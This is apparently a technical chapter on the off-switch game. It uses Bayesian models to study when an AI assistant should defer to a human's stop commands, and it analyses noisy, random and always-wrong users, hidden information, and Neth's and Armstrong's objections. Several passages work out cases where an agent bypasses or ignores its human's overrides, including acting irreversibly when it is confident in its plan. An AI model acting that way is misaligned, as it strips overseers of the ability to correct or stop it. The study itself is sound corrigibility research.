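In *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, Polson, Scott and Windle (2012) proved a result that explains both facts. The probability of any record of yes-or-no answers from a logistic curve equals an exponential multiplied by a mixture of bell curves, all centred on zero and differing only in width. The exponent depends on half the surplus of permissions over overrides.

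If the agent's prior is Gaussian too, each bell curve in the mixture combines with it to give another Gaussian, with mean

(μ/σ² − (n − k)/(2β)) / (1/σ² + ω/β²).

The quantity ω sets the width of that particular bell curve. Because ω is positive and appears only in the denominator of the mean, all the means lie on the same side of zero, and so does their average, which proves the sign rule a second way. More answers of either kind make ω larger on average, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

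Polson and colleagues also give a formula for the average of ω, which comes to (n + k)/4 when U is near zero. Putting that value in the denominator produces a rule of thumb:

estimate ≈ (μ − (n − k)σ²/2β) / (1 + (n + k)σ²/4β²).

For one to four overrides in the running example, the rule of thumb gives 0.4, 0, −0.286 and −0.5, all within about 6% of the exact values. It fails for long runs of the same answer. If she never gives permission, the rule levels off at −2β as n grows, while the true estimate keeps falling. This happens because the rule assumes that her answers stay as informative as they are when U is near zero.

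If the user had told the assistant to go on in her first message, its estimate would have risen from 1 hour to 1.255. This rise of 0.255 hours is less than half the 0.587-hour fall that an override causes, because the assistant thought permission was more likely and so learns less from it. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average to the original 1 hour: 0.697 × 1.255 + 0.303 × 0.413 = 1. For any agent that updates by Bayes' rule, the average change it expects in its estimate is zero.

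### Other levels of uncertainty and noise

Two ordinary statistics are enough to find m(1) for other values of the parameters. Let A be the average chance, over the agent's prior, that she allows the action, and let V be the variance of that chance. After one override, the predicted chance that she will say go on is A − V/(1 − A), so

m(1) = μ − (σ²/β) × (A − V/(1 − A)).

V measures how unsure the agent is about how she tends to answer. If V were zero, an override would not change the agent's forecast of her next command. Holmes and colleagues tabulate both statistics for many different cases, and most of the values in the following table, where μ is always 1, are theirs.

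| σ | β | Threshold, 2βμ/σ² | m(1) | Continuing looks bad after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 0.828 | 9 overrides |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.413 | 3 overrides |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.89 | −0.088 | 1 override |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.60 | 1 override |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.32 | −1.088 | 1 override |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.126 | 1 override |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.708 | 5 overrides |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.862 | 9 overrides |

Uncertainty affects the threshold more strongly than noise does. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the threshold by four, while β must increase fourfold to do the same. The standard deviation is squared in the threshold because it has two effects. A wide prior gives the agent less initial reason to believe in the benefit, and it also includes more large losses that an override could indicate.

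The table omits the intermediate steps, but Holmes and colleagues also list the averages of the first ten powers of her chance of allowing the action for μ = 1, σ = 0.8 and β = 1. These averages are enough to calculate the probability of each run of overrides, and so the estimates. The estimate starts at 1 and falls to 0.60, 0.28, 0.03 and −0.18 after one, two, three and four overrides. It turns negative between the third and fourth overrides, which agrees with the sign rule's threshold of 3.125.

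### Calculating m(n) in practice

The grid of whole hours at the start of the section is already a working method. In general, a program needs four steps:

1. Choose evenly spaced values of U that cover both the prior and the region where the overrides point.
2. At each value, compute the logarithm of the posterior height, −(U − μ)²/2σ² − n ln(1 + exp(U/β)).
3. Subtract the largest of these logarithms from all of them, and take exponentials to get the weights. Without the subtraction, all the weights can be so small that the computer rounds them to zero.
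4. Divide the sum of U times its weight by the sum of the weights.

For smooth curves like these, the sum converges very fast as the spacing shrinks. Pirjol uses the sum as the benchmark for his formulas. For a closely related integral, he puts the error below one part in 10⁴⁰ when the spacing is a tenth of β and σ is larger than β.

Statisticians often use Gauss–Hermite quadrature instead, which replaces an average over a bell curve with a weighted sum at a few chosen points. *Progression to the mean* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' risks, reports that 20 to 30 points are practically indistinguishable from high-precision integration for the average of a logistic curve. The chance of a first override is an average of this kind, so the same number of points is enough. After many overrides, the posterior has moved away from the prior, and points chosen for the prior mostly miss it.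 In the running example, the estimate after 100 overrides is more than four standard deviations below μ. *Variational Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models Using Partially Noncentered Parametrizations* (2012) handles this kind of problem by moving the points to where the curve is concentrated, and ten points are then enough.

In the extreme case a single point sits at the peak of the posterior. *Stochastic Convergence Rates and Applications of Adaptive Quadrature in Bayesian Inference* (2021) notes that the method is then the same as the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a bell curve around its peak. The estimate is simply the position of the peak, which solves

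U = μ − (nσ²/β) × π(U).

This equation is the identity for m(n) with the average response replaced by her response at one value of U. It is easy to solve by trial and error on a calculator, and the solution always has the right sign. In the running example, it gives −0.51 for four overrides and −3.14 for 100, compared with exact answers of −0.53 and −3.22.

Holmes and colleagues' method for the logistic curve is several times faster than numerical integration and very accurate for short runs of identical answers, but its errors grow with the length of the run. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.8, it gives a probability of 0.079 for ten permissions in a row, while the true value is 0.100.

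## What if the human is perfectly rational, random or always wrong?

With β = 1, the inbox user makes moderate errors. The table compares her with three extreme users, keeping the assistant's prior at μ = σ = 1. The last column gives the value of listening, where the assistant hears the user's answer and then picks whichever option looks better.

| The user | Chance of an override | Estimate after one override | Value of deferring | Δ | Value of listening |
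|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational (β = 0) | 0.159 | −0.525 | 1.083 | 0.083 | 1.083 |
| Noisily rational (β = 1) | 0.303 | 0.413 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 1 |
| Random (β = ∞) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 0.841 | 1.288 | −0.083 | −1.083 | 1.083 |

### A human who never errs

The best-known result about the off-switch game is Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

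Deferring to a rational human yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. Compared with acting at once, deferring gains E[max(−U, 0)], the average loss that she prevents. Compared with shutting down, it gains E[max(U, 0)], the average benefit that she allows. Neither average can be negative, and Δ is the smaller of the two. If U could be positive or negative, both averages are positive, and so is Δ. This proof holds for a belief about U of any shape.

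For the inbox assistant, the prevented loss averages 0.083 hours and the benefit 1.083 hours, so Δ is 0.083 hours, or five minutes. An assistant that would tidy without asking a noisy user should ask a rational one. With a Gaussian prior, the general formula is

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ is again the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of a point.

Suppose she says stop. The assistant now knows that U is negative, so it deletes the part of its bell curve above zero and rescales the rest. The result is a *truncated* Gaussian, with mean

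m(1) = μ − σφ(μ/σ)/Φ(−μ/σ).

For μ = σ = 1, a perfectly rational human's order to stop lowers the expected value of U to 1 − 0.2420/0.1587, or −0.525. Further orders don't change this estimate, because she would certainly repeat the order at every value of U that is still possible.

A rational user needs only one override to change the mind of even a very confident assistant. With σ = 0.1, the noisy user needed more than 200. After the rational user's override, the assistant concludes that its best guess had the wrong sign and that tidying would probably lose her only a little time, about 35 seconds by its estimate.

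### Why free information is worth having

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information, usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the theorem's history. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability that takes more evidence into account, such as who the jockey is. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

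Good's theorem concerns an agent that can choose an option now or first make a free observation. If it looks first, it can pick the best option for each possible result e, so looking is worth

Σ P(e) × max E[value of option | e],

where the maximum is over the options. The agent could also look, ignore the result, and take the option it would have chosen anyway. That plan is worth exactly as much as choosing now. Picking the best option for each result cannot do worse, so free information never has negative expected value. Its value is zero only if a single option is best whatever the result.

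This is why no figure in the last column of the table is below 1, the value of acting at once. Deferring can be worth less because it commits the assistant to the user's answer. With the rational user, this commitment loses no value, since the assistant would agree with every decision she made. With the noisy user, the assistant would choose to tidy whatever she answered, so listening is worth 1 hour and deferring only 0.875.

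### A human who answers at random

If β is infinite, the user's orders are random, like the lightning in the hotel example, and give the assistant no information. Its estimate stays at μ however many times the user overrides it. Deferring is worth μ/2, so Δ is −|μ|/2 whether μ is positive or negative.

An agent will eventually heed a human who is almost random but never one who is exactly random. Suppose β is 100 hours. If tidying would save her an hour, she allows it 50.25% of the time; if it would waste an hour, she allows it 49.75% of the time. Each override therefore divides the odds that tidying saves an hour rather than wastes one by about 1.01, and enough overrides will reverse any odds. If she were exactly random, she would be equally likely to override in either case, so her overrides would leave the odds unchanged.

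The assistant stops once overrides outnumber permissions by more than 200. If tidying really would waste an hour, a user this noisy would need to give about 40,000 commands on average to build up that lead. In practice, the assistant would ignore her almost as completely as it would ignore a coin. An agent that is not certain its user is random can behave quite differently, because a long run of identical orders is evidence that the user is not choosing at random.

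### A human who is always wrong

Wängberg and colleagues call a human *anti-rational* if she always picks the worse option. She stops the action when U is zero or more and allows it when U is negative, so an override is proof that the action is not harmful. The assistant deletes the part of its bell curve below zero, and its estimate rises to

μ + σφ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ) = 1.288 hours.

Deferring to her is worth −0.083 hours because she allows the action only when it is harmful. Shutting down would be better, and acting at once would be better still.

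Yet listening to the user who is always wrong is worth as much as listening to the rational user. The assistant can do the opposite of what she says, tidying when she says stop and stopping when she says go on, and it will be right every time. Good's theorem depends on how much information an answer gives, and a reliably wrong answer gives as much as a reliably right one, while a random answer gives none.

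Wängberg and colleagues model human error as a mixture of rational and anti-rational people, so someone who decides by coin toss is an equal mixture of the two. The value of deferring to her is 0.5, the average of the values for a rational person (1.083) and an anti-rational one (−0.083). If the user's chance of error is the same whatever the stakes, the inbox assistant should defer to her only if she is right at least 93% of the time.

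### How a noisy human can reveal more

After four overrides from the noisy user, the assistant's estimate of the action's value is −0.533, slightly below the −0.525 that follows an override from a perfectly rational user. After 100 overrides from the noisy user, it is −3.2. Repeated overrides from the noisy user can therefore lower the estimate further than any number of overrides from a perfectly rational user.

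A perfectly rational user stops a one-minute loss as surely as a ten-hour loss, so her order reveals only the sign of U. A noisily rational user would often let a one-minute loss through, so if she keeps saying stop, a small loss becomes unlikely and a large one more plausible.

With even a little noise, a second override lowers the estimate further. When β = 0.1, or six minutes, the first override lowers it to −0.488 and the second to −0.579. The first figure is above the rational limit because the human might have overridden by mistake.

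A different kind of noise does not have this effect. Suppose the user answers correctly three times out of four, whatever the stakes, and each answer is independent of the others given U. The estimates after one to four overrides are 0.63, 0.15, −0.23 and −0.41. They keep falling towards −0.525 but never pass it, because her answers depend only on the sign of U. Her overrides would reveal the size of a loss only if her error rate depended on the stakes.

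Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the same limit with an example about risotto. A cook compares recipes that differ only in how much butter they contain, and an agent tries to infer how much she likes each one. After 30 comparisons, the agent's average estimate reproduces her preferences but does not quite match her original utility curve. Error-free choices reveal how she ranks the recipes, but not how much better one is than another.

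The additional information about the size of U doesn't help the agent in the off-switch game itself. Shutting down is worth zero, so the agent stops whether U is −0.5 or −5. No pattern of human decisions can make deferring worth more than E[max(U, 0)], its value when the human is rational. The size would matter if the agent had other options, such as an easier way to undo the damage.

### An agent that is certain

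All of these calculations assume that the agent is unsure of U. If the agent is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational, and even then it is no better than taking the right action directly (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Corollary 1).

If the agent is certain that U is positive, deferring changes its expected payoff by −U(1 − π(U)), where 1 − π(U) is the chance that the human wrongly stops the action. If it is certain that U is negative, the change is π(U)U, where π(U) is the chance that she wrongly allows it. Both changes are negative unless she is sure to choose correctly, because the agent expects her to disagree with it only by mistake. For example, an assistant that is certain tidying would save an hour expects to lose 0.269 hours, or about 16 minutes, by deferring to a user with β = 1.

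The assistant also cannot learn anything from her orders. Its belief is concentrated on the single value U, so m(n) equals U after any number of overrides. If the assistant also believes that she is perfectly rational, it considers an order to stop impossible. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so the updated belief is undefined.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that the result holds even when the agent's certainty is unjustified, because an agent that is certain makes the same calculation whether it is right or wrong. They conclude that agents should not rely on models, such as ordinary neural networks, that estimate a person's utility without measuring the uncertainty of the estimate.

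### A rational human who does not know everything

Theorem 1 requires the human to reason well and to know U. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that she knows U in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the agent each see part of the situation, and both know the rules and share the same payoff.

In one of their examples, about deleting files, the user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code that works on one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth zero.

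| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can base her decision only on her version number. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

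The assistant's best plan is to run legacy code without asking, since it is worth +1 on average and can do little harm, and to ask about modern code, which can crash the computer. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This plan raises the average payoff to 1.75, so the assistant runs code without asking her half the time, even though she never reasons badly.

In Tong's warehouse example, the robot also knew something its operator did not, but the remedy was an agreement that a request means danger. The user in the file example does not need to infer anything from being asked. She gives the same answers under both plans, and the gain comes entirely from the cases in which the assistant does not ask.

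Garber and colleagues also prove a general condition under which Theorem 1 still holds. If the agent's observations add nothing to what the human already knows about the situation, there is an optimal plan in which the agent always defers, even if the human does not know everything. They also show that there is an optimal plan in which the agent never defers if the human's observations add nothing to the agent's.

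Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the file example, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the user sees only the first digit, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. This raises the average payoff, which both players share, to 4/3, but it gives the user less control because the assistant asks half as often.

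### Letting the agent explain itself

One remedy is for the assistant to tell her what it knows. In the file example, if it can report which code it has, she can approve exactly the two combinations that work, which raises the average payoff to 2 and makes always asking optimal. An earlier version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), proves that always asking is optimal whenever the agent can communicate everything it has observed. More communication also never lowers the best achievable payoff.

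Limited communication can still make the agent defer less. In an example adapted from theirs, the assistant sees which of three jobs it has, the user sees which of four situations she is in, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Payoff from going ahead | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 15 | −30 | −3 |
| Situation 2 | −30 | 15 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −30 | −30 | 4 |
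| Situation 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the assistant can send no information, it should always ask. The user agrees only in situation 4, and the average payoff is 7.5. With two possible messages, the assistant's best plan is to use them to distinguish job 1 from job 2, where mistakes greatly reduce the payoff, and to do job 3 without asking. This plan has an average payoff of 9.83. If the assistant asked about all three jobs, two of them would have to share a message, and the best average payoff would be 9.75. With three messages, the user can learn everything, so the assistant goes back to always asking, and the average payoff is 10.33.

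In the 2024 paper, the value for job 3 in situation 3 corresponds to 3 instead of 4. With that value, always asking ties with doing job 3 unasked, so the paper's example does not quite prove that the assistant defers less. Using 4 in the table breaks the tie. The probability of job 3 can also be made as close to one as desired if its payoffs shrink to match, so one more message can turn an assistant that always asks into one that hardly ever does.

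The agent bypasses the human only when this raises the payoff they share. Garber and colleagues argue that she might still have reason to mind, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. They leave open whether such examples are common in real life.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single payoff in the same game with five, for deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that a lower-ranked goal cannot outweigh a higher-ranked one. He proves that such an agent accepts correction in the one-round game even when each side has private information. The agent defers because of this ranking, rather than because it expects deferring to serve the human best. In the original file example, where the assistant cannot describe its code, always asking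 would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1.

### Neth's objection

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that real agents may not meet its conditions. In his version of the hotel example, Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, where 45 is the booking's average value if she would like the hotel. Rob therefore asks, even though he is 90% sure she would like it.

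Suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, since Rob might mishear her or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, a refusal would leave Rob 84% sure that Alice dislikes the hotel, but he would still want to book it. She loses only 5 on average if she dislikes it and gains 45 if she likes it, so his estimate is about +2.8.

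The inbox assistant tolerates more error, deferring as long as fewer than about 7% of the user's answers are misleading. If it expected tidying to save two hours instead of one, the limit would be 0.4%. However small the error rate, asking is a mistake if the assistant is confident enough beforehand.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that an agent may bypass a human who errs. Neth argues that the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down the right reward function, as the agent would defer anyway. But if the human's answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, and the right prior may be as hard to write down as the reward function. A referee objected that an agent should sometimes overrule a mistaken human. Neth agrees that this looks reasonable if the agent's prior is reasonable, but says it can look very bad if the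 prior is strange.

Benavoli and colleagues partly answer the worry about lying. They prove that when the human's errors follow a fixed rule, honesty is her best policy, because she and the agent want the same thing. This does not help with misheard answers or self-deception. If her errors are random, a false message can be the better choice, because it may offset a slip she is about to make. Designers also could not simply program the agent to assume that people never mislead, because, as Neth notes, such an agent would do badly at tasks that require an accurate picture of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

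His other argument is that the assumptions of Good's theorem may not hold. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value, but some agents follow other decision rules. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Good also assumes that observing changes only the agent's beliefs, whereas a proposal from Rob might change what Alice wants.

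The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is too slow for many large problems, so real agents will have to approximate it. If the inbox assistant has a perfectly rational user but expects to do the opposite of what her answer implies in more than 7% of cases, it would do better not to ask her. The calculation is the same as for misleading answers, except that the assistant makes the mistake.

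No one knows how often any of this would lead an agent to bypass its user. Neth argues that misleading answers are too common to assume the problem is rare, and that even one case could be a serious problem if the action is irreversible. His example, borrowed from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An agent that was confident enough in the plan and slightly doubtful of people's answers would go ahead without asking.

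## What if the agent does not know how reliable the human is?

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows how often its user errs, either through β or through Neth's ε. In practice it would have to learn this from the same commands it uses to learn about U. If she stops an action that it considers good, that is evidence both that the action is worse than it thought and that she is less reliable than it thought.

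Bayes' rule handles the two questions together. The assistant starts with a joint belief, which gives a probability to every combination of U and β. If it treats the two as independent at the start, then after n overrides each combination has a weight proportional to

P(U) × P(β) × (1/(1 + exp(U/β)))ⁿ.

Adding the weights over all values of β gives the belief about U, and adding them over all values of U gives the belief about the user.

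*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of update to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In one scenario, a person wants cups kept close to the table, but none of the goals the robot considers includes this preference. These goals can't explain her push, so the robot's estimate of her reliability falls. The paper treats a low estimate as a sign that the robot has failed to understand her. Carelessness on her part would lower the estimate in the same way, and in both cases the robot learns little about her goal.

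How much the assistant attributes an override to a bad action rather than an unreliable human depends on its prior. Suppose the assistant (μ = σ = 1) thinks its user is equally likely to be noisily rational with β = 1 or to answer by tossing a coin.

| Overrides | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is tossing a coin | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Estimate of U, in hours | 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.29 | −0.12 |

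The first override makes the user look less reliable, because a user choosing at random would stop the assistant half the time, while the assistant expected a noisily rational user to do so only 30% of the time. As the overrides accumulate, harmful tidying explains them better than chance does, and the assistant's doubt about her reliability fades. The assistant stops after seven overrides, compared with three when it knew that β was 1.

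### A stuck switch and a coin

Now suppose the user is perfectly rational, except for a 10% chance that her messages carry no information. In one version, a fault in the app turns every message she sends into "stop". In the other, she chooses each message by tossing a coin.

If the messages carry no information, tidying is still worth 1 hour on average. If they come from a rational user, an override means that it is worth −0.525. Writing c for the probability that the messages are uninformative, the assistant's estimate is

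m(n) = c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−0.525).

| Overrides | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, stuck switch | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Estimate, stuck switch | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| c, coin | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Estimate, coin | −0.130 | −0.298 | −0.402 | −0.461 | −0.524 |

A rational user had a 15.9% chance of saying stop, and a stuck switch was certain to send that command. After one override, the probability c that the switch is stuck is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.159), or 0.41. A second override doesn't change c, because a stuck switch and a rational user who has already said stop are both certain to repeat the command. If the agent instead suspects that the user is tossing a coin, each further override halves the odds of that, because a coin has only a 50% chance of repeating its last result. The agent's estimate of the value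 of not shutting down then tends to −0.525.

With the stuck switch, the assistant thinks tidying has a 65% chance of doing harm, but it continues because the possible saving is larger than the likely loss. It would stop if the initial chance of a fault were below about 7.7%. With the coin, the initial suspicion matters much less. Even an assistant that started 99% sure she was tossing a coin would stop after 11 overrides.

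*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of the stuck-switch result. If two possible worlds produce the same observations but call for different actions, any procedure that relies on those observations will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, however many observations it collects. The proof does not rule out telling the worlds apart through direct, reliable statements of preference or through interventions. For example, the assistant could propose something that its user certainly wants, and a single "go on" in response would prove that the switch works.

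In the coin example, a perfectly rational user never contradicts herself, so if the assistant receives both an override and a permission, it becomes certain that the user is tossing a coin. Its estimate returns to 1 hour, and no later command can change it. A user who misclicked once would lose all influence. The assistant can avoid this by allowing for occasional slips in its model of a rational user.

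It also matters whether a user's unreliability is permanent. Suppose every user is rational but sends the wrong message 5% of the time, independently each time. One override gives an estimate of −0.130, the same as with the coin. A second lowers it to −0.499, compared with −0.298 for the coin, because two mistakes in a row are unlikely. The distinction only matters when commands repeat. With a single command, the mixture of rational and anti-rational people that Wängberg and colleagues use gives the same answer whether or not a person's type is permanent.

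The more confident an assistant is in its plan, the more likely it is to attribute an override to a faulty switch. If it had expected tidying to save two hours instead of one, a single override would have raised its estimated chance of a fault from 10% to 83% and lowered its estimate of the time saved only to 1.60 hours.

### When every command repeats the same mistake

An attentive and consistent user can still be wrong. She may believe that the assistant is about to delete her tax records when it is only going to archive newsletters, and she will believe this each time she types "stop".

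To model this, suppose that she judges U + b instead of U. The error b is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ω², it is independent of U, and it stays the same for every command. Her commands then tell the assistant about the sum J = U + b, which has mean μ and variance σ² + ω². The assistant can compute its estimate of J with the earlier method, using the larger variance. For two independent Gaussians, the average of U given the sum is

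E[U | J] = μ + (σ²/(σ² + ω²)) × (J − μ).

So only the fraction σ²/(σ² + ω²) of any shift in J reaches U, and the assistant attributes the rest to her mistake. With μ = σ = β = 1:

| Overrides | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of U, no lasting error | 1 | 0.413 | 0 | −0.302 | −0.533 |
| Estimate of J, ω = 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.557 | −0.913 | −1.166 |
| Estimate of U, ω = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.044 | −0.083 |

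When ω is 1, the estimate of U shifts half as much as the estimate of J, and the assistant stops after four overrides instead of three. When ω is 2, the estimate of U shifts only a fifth as much, so the estimate of J has to fall below −4 before the estimate of U turns negative. That takes about 37 overrides.

If she acts on her mistaken judgement without noise (β = 0), the result resembles the stuck switch. With ω = 1, one override lowers the estimate of U to 0.084, and further overrides have no effect because she was certain to repeat the first. If she made a new error of the same size each time, the first override would also lower the estimate to 0.084, but the second would lower it to −0.33.

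More commands of the same kind therefore do little to correct a shared mistake. Another person's opinion would help if that person did not share the mistake, and a different question might help too. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that learns preferences by asking people to compare two movements. Its model has a separate reliability value for every question and every feature of the movements. A value of zero means that the person ignored that feature when she answered, so the robot draws no conclusion about it. The robot chooses which features each question should draw her attention to. The inbox assistant could, for example, ask about newsletters rather than "tidying".

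Some mistakes also become smaller as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person whose estimate of what she wants improves over time. Her total error grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so her average error shrinks towards zero, and the agent should give more weight to her later commands than to her earlier ones.

### A human who presses as often as it takes

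If the user learns that the assistant stops after three overrides, she can decide once that she wants it to stop and then send three messages. An assistant that counts these as three judgements lowers its estimate to −0.302 and stops. But she made only one noisy judgement, so the correct estimate is 0.413. An assistant that recognises this will stay at 0.413 however many messages she sends, so she can no longer stop it by repeating herself.

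This problem does not arise if the human is perfectly rational. She then sends three messages exactly when U is negative, and an assistant that understands this calculates an expected value of −0.525 and stops.

Repetition can also become informative again when messages take effort. Benavoli and colleagues consider messages that take more effort the longer they are. Suppose each "stop" takes a rational user three minutes and the assistant needs three of these messages before it stops. She will send all three only if tidying would lose her more than nine minutes, so receiving all three lowers the estimate to −0.65 hours.

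Researchers disagree about whether an agent should assume that people behave strategically. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* human, who pursues her goal, from a *pedagogic* human, who also chooses her actions to teach the robot. For example, if walking on the grass is allowed, a literal human might walk on either the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic human walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic.

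A literal robot with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof compares both pairs with a literal robot and a literal human. The pair with the pedagogic human cannot do worse than this baseline, because she adapts to the literal robot. If the robot is pedagogic instead, the pair cannot do better than the baseline, because a literal robot is already the best response to a literal human.

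Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which carried a penalty. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them. Even from those trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the penalties slightly better than the pedagogic robot did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70% of the would-be teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. Estimating how pedagogic people were did not improve the pedagogic robot's performance either.

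One reason is that a model can predict behaviour better than its rival but recover goals less well. Milli and Dragan construct a case with nine observations where one model gives the behaviour four times the probability its rival does, but gives the true goals a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). The paper misprints an exponent in the second of these probabilities, which would reverse the comparison, but the example works once corrected. An assistant could likewise improve its forecasts of its user's commands without improving its estimate of U.

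In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) defend the pedagogic approach. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only correct move for the shape she wants, but one of two correct moves for the other. Suppose the robot initially assigns her shape probability b and does not expect her to signal. Seeing her place the block at the side raises this probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot thinks she is. If b is below one third, the probability stays below one half, and the robot builds the wrong shape whatever she does. A robot that expects her to signal treats the side move as a deliberate choice of her shape and becomes certain that she wants it.

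Lazarski and Fisac argue that such a robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. Their theorem covers tasks where signalling has no downside for the human, and their example uses simulated players, while Milli and Dragan's results come from real people. With an off switch, such a robot can also give people less control, as when it counts the noisy user's three messages as one judgement.

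### Behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

All these calculations begin with a prior about the human, such as the 90% chance that she is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the assistant cannot learn that figure just by watching her, however long it watches.

They describe a person with two components, a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The simplest example reverses both components. Define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then

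−p(−R) = p(R),

so a person who competently pursues her goals behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. Observing her in more situations does not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

In the off-switch game, the reversed pair corresponds to a human who is always wrong. If the assistant considers its user equally likely to be perfectly rational or always wrong, an override raises the chance that she is always wrong from 50% to 84% and leaves the estimate of U at exactly 1 hour. If the initial chance that she is always wrong is only 10%, the estimate falls to +0.147 hours after the first override and stays there however many follow.

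Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
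- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, and what she wants is to avoid doing exactly what she does.

The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each of the human's biases and how strong it is. This last step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic explanation is short.

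They conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people want or how they err that the agent could not learn from any amount of observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. The assistant's prior over types of user is one such assumption.

### Where an estimate of reliability can come from

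An agent that rules out perverse users still faces a milder version of the problem. Only the ratio of U to β matters, so a user who allows an action 73% of the time may have an hour at stake and β = 1, or ten hours and β = 10. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related difficulty in economics, where many combinations of preferences and beliefs fit the same choices unless the researcher adds further restrictions. If the researcher knows the reward, for example that a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, the choices can reveal the player's beliefs.

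An agent can also use a known reward to estimate β. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adds payments of known size to the options and estimates each person's β from how much the payments change their choices. If the inbox assistant added a benefit known to be worth an hour, the odds of permission, exp(U/β), would be multiplied by about 2.7 for a user with β = 1, but only by about 1.1 for a user with β = 10.

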